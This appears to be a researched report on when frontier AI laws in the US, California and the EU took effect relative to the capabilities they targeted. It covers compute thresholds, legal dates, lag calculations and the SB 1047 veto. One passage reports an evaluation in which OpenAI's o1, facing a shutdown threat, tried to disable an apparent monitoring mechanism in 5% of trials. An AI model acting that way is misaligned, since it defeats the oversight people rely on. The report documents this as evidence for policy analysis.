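# When frontier AI laws took effect relative to the capabilities they targeted

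## What frontier AI laws target, and how to date a law and a capability

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. These models learn from very broad data and can do many kinds of work they weren't specifically built for. Examples in 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Most AI regulation covers particular uses, such as hiring or lending, but frontier laws cover what the model itself might do, either when someone misuses it or when it acts on its own.

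President Biden issued an early set of frontier AI rules by executive order in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, included rules for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 that same year, then signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. A briefing from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York and Illinois followed. Whether these rules came before or after the capabilities that worried their drafters depends on which dates are compared, because laws and capabilities can each be dated in several ways.

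### Why the laws count operations

A legislature that wants to regulate the most capable models needs a way to identify them. Capability is a poor test because nobody knows it for certain until the model exists. EU legislators acknowledged in the AI Act's recitals that a model's full range of abilities may become clear only after its release. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to use because a developer can calculate it in advance from the planned sizes of the model and its training data.

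When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of "frontier model", SB 53 requires it to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex that judgment is, and whether outsiders can check it (full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These criteria show what legislators wanted from a definition, and a count of operations meets each one reasonably well.

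SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. For scale, SB 1047, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used the term "computing cluster" for machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, which the same cluster would reach in about 28 hours. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

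A fixed threshold becomes outdated. Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties, and the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter had assumed that the chapter would concern 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that by some estimates hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. A threshold can also miss dangerous models. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 allow that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation. The federal order of June 2026, as published in the Federal Register, instead leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

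### Four definitions of danger

A count of operations determines which models a law covers, but each text defines the harm separately. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a type of model. SB 1047 defines a harm, the EU's code lists risks, and SB 53 defines a risk of harm above a certain size.

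| Text and term | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of human control | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023): "dual-use foundation model" | Substantially lower barriers for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use them | Powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | A serious risk to security, the economy or public health; no figure |
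| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed): "critical harm" | Creation or use of such a weapon | Attack on critical infrastructure, by the model or on its precise instructions | Conduct under limited human oversight that would be a crime in a person | Mass casualties; for the second and third dangers, $500 million of damage also suffices |
| EU Code of Practice (2025): "specified systemic risks" | Significantly lower barriers, or greater impact, for attacks or accidents | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Humans unable to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | No figure |
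| SB 53 (2025): "catastrophic risk" | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon | Cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Evasion of the control of its developer or user | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |

All four texts cover the same three dangers, though they were written over two years by people with quite different politics and powers. All four also list radiological and nuclear weapons alongside biological and chemical ones. The EU's code adds harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers, SB 1047 adds a catch-all for other harms of comparable gravity, and SB 53 lists theft, extortion, assault and murder by an unsupervised model alongside cyberattack.

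Dating when a danger arrived depends on a law's wording, which determines what would count as evidence. Under the executive order, a laboratory test could be enough, because a model that substantially lowers the barrier for a would-be weapon maker fits the definition even if the developer has added safeguards to stop such use. Under SB 1047, a critical harm exists only once the casualties or damage have occurred, although the bill would have required developers to assess the chance of such harm beforehand. An early version of the bill was closer to the order. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it was built on "hazardous capability", the capacity of a model to enable harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with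 other tools. The final texts of both California bills keep part of this idea by excluding harm from information that people could have found elsewhere. SB 53 changed in a similar way. Late amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 53's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of the deaths or the damage, and these must arise from one of the listed kinds of conduct (weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or evasion of control). The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* wrongly lists the death toll and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. The part on cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out unsupervised, so it excludes a break-in that a criminal directs step by step, whereas the order and the EU's code both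 reach models that make human attackers more effective. The date on which models became useful to human hackers therefore fits the order and the code well but fits SB 53 poorly.

### The dates of a law

A law has up to five relevant dates: when it is proposed; when a legislature or head of government enacts it; when it becomes binding on companies; when it becomes enforceable, meaning an authority can punish companies that don't comply; and when it is first used, for example when a company files a required report or an authority opens a case.

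SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, signed by the governor in September, and took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after its introduction. California's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024 but never became law, so it has no signing or effective date.

The AI Act is harder to date. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. Its official title bears the date 13 June 2024, but AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) gives the date of enactment as 13 March, the day of the European Parliament's vote. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its requirements applied on that day, as the law firm Kennedys notes in its guide *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

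Article 113, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated law, applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines. The Act names no early date for the investigative powers in Articles 88 to 93, so they start on its general date of 2 August 2026. In March 2025, when the European Commission's guidelines still suggested that enforcement would begin that August, Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) argued from the articles that it could not begin until August 2026. The Commission now gives the 2026 date too.

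In the year between, companies had to assess and reduce systemic risks and notify the Commission of models in development. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it could not punish a breach. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

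Under Article 111, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and changed other paragraphs of both articles, but it did not change any of the dates for general-purpose models.

### The dates of a capability

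Capabilities are also hard to date, because different events can mark their arrival, and those events can be years apart. A researcher may measure a capability in a test. A developer may declare one under its safety framework, its published plan naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. Or the capability may become evident through real misuse or an accident. A test result depends on the test and the chosen pass mark. A declaration depends on the company's own threshold and its candor. An incident is hard to dispute, but by then the harm the law was meant to prevent has already happened.

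SB 53 distinguishes tests from incidents. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. The other types all require injury, death or catastrophic damage. So researchers could know about a dangerous ability from tests for years without any event that the law counts as an incident.

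Claude Opus 4 provides a cautious declared date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards for the threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reached no such conclusion for Opus 4, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company was applying the safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May. The date marks when Anthropic first acted as though one of its models might have the capability, which is weaker than a finding that it did.

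### Lag, and one example

Lag is the time from the date on which someone shows a capability to the date on which a rule aimed at it becomes binding or enforceable:

lag = date of the rule − date of the capability

The lags below are counted from 22 May 2025, the date used here for the capability to help with biological and chemical weapons. A negative lag means that the rule came before the capability.

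| Date of the rule | Lag in days |
|---|---|
| EU duties bind providers of new models, 2 August 2025 | 72 |
| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 224 |
| EU enforcement powers begin, 2 August 2026 | 437 |
| EU duties bind providers of models already on the market, 2 August 2027 | 802 |

Even for the same statute and model, the measured lag depends on which dates are compared. A defender of the EU's record can cite the 72 days between Anthropic's announcement and the date the Act's duties took effect, which is quick for a regulator, or point out that the EU had adopted the Act 343 days before the announcement. A critic can cite the 437 days between the announcement and the date those duties became enforceable, on the ground that a duty nobody can enforce is close to a request.

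For Opus 4 itself, the gap is 802 days. The chairs of the EU's code named it among the models that the systemic-risk duties cover, but it has a longer deadline because Anthropic released it ten weeks before those duties began. A rival model with the same abilities, released in September 2025, would have had to comply from its first day on the market. The 72-day figure is therefore a fair measure of how soon the EU's rules applied to new models with the capability, but not to Opus 4, the model that prompted the count.

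Changing the capability date affects the lag as much as changing the law's date. If a test had shown the same ability six months earlier, every figure in the table would rise by about 180 days. If only real misuse counted as proof, and the first case occurred in September 2026, the lag for the EU's enforcement powers would be negative.

A lag also doesn't show whether a rule lasted. Biden signed his order, which defined exactly this danger, 570 days before Anthropic's announcement, so by that measure the United States was well ahead. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, a new order rescinded it on 20 January 2025. That was 122 days before Opus 4 came out.

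## The 2023 executive order and the vetoed California bill, 2023 to January 2025

Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks for its first year, on subjects from housing to visas, but its duties on frontier developers were all in one short passage, section 4.2. In the same period, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required much more of the same companies, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Both the order and the bill addressed dangers that researchers had only begun to look for in real models.

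### A reporting duty under a 1950 defense law

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden had to base the duty on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department later explained its legal authority in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

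Section 4.2 was a narrow basis for safety policy because it let the government collect information but not order a safeguard or delay a release. The Bureau also had to justify questions about biological weapons as part of a study of industry. It first argued that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and radar already used AI and would need frontier models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well developers guarded them against attack. The Bureau raised the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons only after that.

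Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on three subjects. They had to describe their current and planned training runs, including the physical and digital security around them. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model) and how the weights were protected. Finally, they had to share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous or faulty behavior, and explain what they had done in response.

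The order left the testing method to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had until 26 July 2024 (270 days) to write guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim duty covered only tests that companies had chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested its model on one of these subjects had nothing to report about it.

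Commerce also had to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered. Until it did, the order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and 10^20 operations per second for clusters in a single data center. Outside estimates indicate that no general-purpose model released while the order was in force exceeded 10^26 operations, and that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 passed the biological threshold in June 2024.

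The duty still had some effect, because it also applied to companies that were planning to train a model above the threshold. Section 4.2 gave Commerce 90 days to start, until 28 January 2024. On 26 January, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and three days later the White House announced the order's first results in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). A binding duty on frontier developers had taken 88 days from signature, which is very fast for any regulation. The Bureau could act this quickly because it already had the legal power, a standing survey program and a short list of companies to write to.

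### What companies reported, and the rule that never became final

The public account of the reports is one sentence long. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) used nearly the same words. Neither document named a company, gave the number that had replied or described a test result. The Defense Production Act protects such information as confidential, so the omissions are unsurprising, but outsiders can establish only that reports arrived. They can't tell whether any report described a dangerous capability, or whether an official acted on one.

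A single survey also goes out of date quickly. The Bureau's proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have made reporting quarterly. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, each company above the thresholds would have emailed the Bureau a list of any training runs over 10^26 operations and any large clusters that it had begun or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would have replied with detailed questions on the subjects in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, then 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

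The rule would have imposed a small burden. The Bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all of them together. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The rule would also have changed the definition of a cluster, dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data center and raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

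The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, warned that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, and expected a final rule within months. The comment period closed on 11 October. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office 101 days later, and quarterly reporting never began.

### The revocation and what outlasted it

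Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) among 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The preamble criticizes diversity programs, open borders and climate regulation, and does not mention AI.

An order issued three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the reasons. It described the earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and directed three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

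Revoking the order therefore did not cancel all the work done under it. The law firm Wiley noted that agencies had already met nearly all of the order's deadlines, so the important question was what would happen to their guidance and projects (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth could not tell which actions agencies should stop, or whether final rules based partly on the order would survive (*The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, National Law Review, 2025).

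One of the rules they had in mind was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced chips and of some model weights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule remains codified and legally in effect, but the Bureau's declared policy is not to enforce it. Trump's first-day list also left out two orders on AI that Biden had signed in his last weeks, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity. Trump revoked the data-center order on 23 July 2025, according to the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

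The most durable part was voluntary testing. Commerce had set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. By that October it had completed one test. The agreements did not depend on the Defense Production Act or on any threshold, and they continued under Trump, whose administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In May 2026 Commerce announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. A month later Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's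 order.

In January 2025, the only US federal requirement that companies report on frontier models ended after 360 days.

### SB 1047: what the bill required

California's bill would have required developers to take certain actions as well as report them. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, and lawmakers amended it five times between early June and 22 August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The details below come from the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed, as given in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

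The California bill would have covered a model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Once computing cost less than one dollar per 10^18 operations, a model could pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

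Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as states. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, and had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. This mattered to companies such as Meta that publish their weights, because early critics had feared the bill would make them responsible for shutting down copies they could not control.

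The company then had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm (the mass casualties or $500 million of damage in the bill's definition), how those tests allowed for later modification of the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. Senior staff had to take responsibility for the protocol and review it every year. The company would have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one.

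Before a model's release, the California bill would have required its developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill, unlike Biden's order, would have banned the developer from releasing the model or even using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

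The bill's "reasonable care" standard left much to the courts' judgment. It directed them to consider, among other things, whether a company's protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company could have defended itself partly by showing that its rivals did no more. This approach would have suited a field without settled standards, but if every developer had been careless, the legal standard might have become weaker too.

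The bill would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and each year after that. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. A theft of weights, a failure of critical controls or a model acting without a user's request would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Unlike most of the incident types that SB 53 lists, these did not require anyone to be hurt.

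**Other companies and employees.** The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut those customers off. It would have barred developers from punishing employees who told the state they were concerned about critical harm, and required developers to give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company. Both rules would have treated contractors and unpaid safety advisers as employees.

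### When each part would have applied

The bill gave no starting date for most of these duties. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute with no specified date takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after enactment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) lists the bill as non-urgent, so this default would have applied. If the governor had signed the bill on 29 September 2024, the core duties would have taken effect on 1 January 2025.

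| Part of SB 1047 | Date it would have applied |
|---|---|
| Protection against theft, shutdown capability, safety protocol | 1 January 2025 |
| Risk assessment, safeguards, ban on release at unreasonable risk | 1 January 2025 |
| Incident reports and statements of compliance | 1 January 2025 |
| Duties of cluster operators, protection of whistleblowers | 1 January 2025 |
| Lawsuits by the Attorney General for court orders and damages | 1 January 2025 |
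| Penalties based on the cost of training | Violations from 1 January 2026 |
| Yearly audits by an outside firm | 1 January 2026 |
| Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | 1 January 2026 |
| Rules for auditors, updated thresholds, state guidance | By 1 January 2027, then yearly |

The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. Since a covered model cost at least $100 million to train from scratch, these caps were at least $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company whose only violation was not publishing its protocol would have faced a lawsuit and a court order, but not one of these penalties. Cluster operators risked much smaller penalties of $50,000 for a first violation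 and no more than $10 million for a series of related violations.

Had the California bill become law, developers would have had duties in 2025 that the Attorney General could enforce in court, though without the large penalties. The audits would have begun in 2026, but the Government Operations Agency would have had until the end of that year to write the rules for auditors. The first audits might therefore have relied only on general best practice.

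The new board would have supervised this rulemaking, mainly by approving the agency's regulations and guidance, including the update of the 10^26 threshold due by 1 January 2027. If the agency missed that deadline, the old threshold would have stayed in force. The board would have had no power to license models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The legislature would have appointed four, including two academics. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

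A separate part of the bill planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the state budget provided the money.

### The argument over hypothetical risks, and the veto

Opponents said the bill would drive research out of the state. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for his veto, saying SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and put the state's lead in AI at tremendous risk (CalChamber 2024). Opponents also complained that the bill regulated dangers nobody had observed, which matters more for a comparison of dates. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. That September Newsom publicly asked which risks were demonstrable and which were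 hypothetical, and said he could not solve for everything. The legislature gave critics some support by warning in its own findings of what "future development" in AI might make possible.

Wiener answered that the bill was a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the large companies had already promised to do, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported. By then the leading developers had pledged to the White House, and at an international summit in Seoul, to test their models for severe risks. Wiener's argument was a good reply to anyone who thought the duties outlandish, and it made it awkward for those companies to call the risks imaginary. It was a weaker reply to Lofgren, since a company may sensibly test for a danger that turns out not to exist.

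In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He objected to how this bill chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

Newsom first argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. The bill's text partly supports this argument. The agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations from 2027, but the statute fixed the minimum training cost at $100 million, so the agency could not have extended the rules to cheaper models. However, this is a reason for a broader law, which the industry would have resisted even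 more.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The pre-training duties did apply to every covered model regardless of its use. But the bill banned release only if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which its basic functions would rarely create. A test based on setting would also be poorly suited to the bill's main dangers, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever it is used, and that person is more likely to ask a general chatbot than a system in a hospital or a bank.

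Finally, he demanded rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but he didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Wiener replied the same day that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill, called the veto the loss of the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails on AI development in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

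Newsom said he preferred evidence-based work and cited, as an example, the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. SB 1047 would have required California's audit rules to follow the same institute's guidance. Trump revoked Biden's order 113 days after the veto, when SB 1047's core duties would have been in force for 19 days.

### What models could do in 2023 and 2024

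The best evidence on biological weapons came from two experiments on people, and neither found a clear effect. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The experts received a research version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. Participants worked through tasks from the stages of making and releasing a biological agent, and judges scored their answers out of 10.

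Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest real effect. It also tested only whether people could find and organize information, not whether they could grow a pathogen in a laboratory.

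The think tank RAND ran a longer exercise in 2023, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. They had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, and experts then judged whether the plans were feasible. The plans made with a model were not significantly more viable than the others. The exercise was closer to a real plot than OpenAI's separate tasks were, but with about a dozen teams, it could have detected only a large difference.

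The first sign of a change came 17 days before the veto. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Under its safety framework OpenAI rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model rated no higher than medium after safeguards. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) gave these ratings:

| Area | Rating of o1 in 2024 |
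|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium |

OpenAI had rated its previous flagship, GPT-4o, low risk for weapons. It rated o1 higher because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged that o1 did not enable non-experts to create one, since that takes hands-on laboratory skill. The weapons clause of Biden's definition concerned help to non-experts, so by OpenAI's assessment o1, the most worrying model of September 2024, did not meet it.

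In cybersecurity, results depended heavily on how much help the model had. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly known software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given a description of each flaw, but only 7% when it also had to find the flaw itself. The order's definition covered automated discovery and exploitation together, and in 2024 models were weaker at discovery. o1-preview received its low rating because it solved only 26.7% of hacking competition problems at high-school level, none at college level and 2.5% at professional level.

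Evidence on loss of control was the thinnest. For the system card of the full o1 model, released on 5 December 2024, the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme against its developers. The testers told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs, then let it find documents suggesting that its developers would shut it down for doing so. In 5% of these trials, o1 tried to disable what appeared to be a mechanism monitoring it. The setting was artificial and the instruction extreme, and OpenAI kept its low rating for autonomy because o1 showed too little skill at copying itself, improving itself or acquiring resources. But Biden's order had listed evading oversight by deception as one of its three dangers, and 46 days before the order was revoked, a developer published a measured rate at which its model attempted something close to this.

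## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models, 2021 to August 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the EU's AI Act had been in force for 172 days, but its rules for general-purpose models would not apply for another 194 days. The EU had started long before the White House but moved much more slowly, partly because its first proposal did not address these models.

### A proposal about uses

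The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by what people used it for. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit and policing. Chatbot providers would have had to make sure users were told they were talking to a machine. The proposal would have added no requirements for most other AI software.

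The scheme depended on the "intended purpose" that a provider declared for its system. A tool for ranking job applicants has an obvious purpose, but a language model that can also write software and answer questions about chemistry does not. The model's developer could have sold it without any high-risk duties, which would have fallen on whichever company turned it into a hiring tool. This gap already mattered in 2021, since OpenAI had presented GPT-3 almost a year earlier.

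Member states were the first to try to fill the gap. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a draft with an article that mainly exempted general-purpose systems. The Council's agreed position of 6 December 2022 would instead have required developers to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might put their general-purpose systems to a high-risk use, once the Commission had adapted those requirements in a later act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, 588 days after the original proposal, so the Council had drafted its position before ChatGPT was available.

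The European Parliament had time to react, and its position of 14 June 2023 contained a separate article on "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to test it throughout its development, register it in an EU database, and identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The article had no compute threshold, so a university releasing a small model would have had the same duties as OpenAI releasing GPT-4.

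### The dispute of late 2023

The Council, the Parliament and the Commission then had to agree on one text. In October 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed two tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. In November France, Germany and Italry rejected binding rules for the models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish descriptions of their models and initially face no sanctions.

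The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the risk lies in how people use it, not in the technology itself. They also had companies to protect, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building their own models and lobbied against the rules. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 ten months later. The objection to both arguments is that a model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous in any setting.

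The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the binding rules, and the parties reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The agreement kept Spain's two tiers but gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted by letting providers use codes of practice to show that they complied. The negotiators set the upper tier's threshold at 10^25 operations, which the Commission said at the time covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Unlike the general threshold in Biden's order, signed 40 days earlier, the EU's therefore covered existing models from the start, although the attached duties came later.

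The remaining steps took almost eight months. As European Sources Online records, the Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August.

By then the text described dangers that the 2021 proposal had not addressed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites recital 110, whose examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, unintended loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination and disinformation at scale. The Parliament voted for the text in the same quarter that OpenAI and RAND published inconclusive experiments on biological attacks, so on biological weapons, at least, the EU legislated before it had evidence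 of the capability.

### Duties for all providers, and extra ones for the largest models

A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act divides the duties as follows:

| Article | Which models | Duty of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | All, with an exemption for open-source models | Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request |
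| 53(1)(b) | All, with the same exemption | Inform companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limits |
| 53(1)(c) | All | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| 53(1)(d) | All | Publish a summary of the content used for training |
| 52(1) | Systemic risk | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 55(1)(a) | Systemic risk | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing |
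| 55(1)(b) | Systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level |
| 55(1)(c) | Systemic risk | Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
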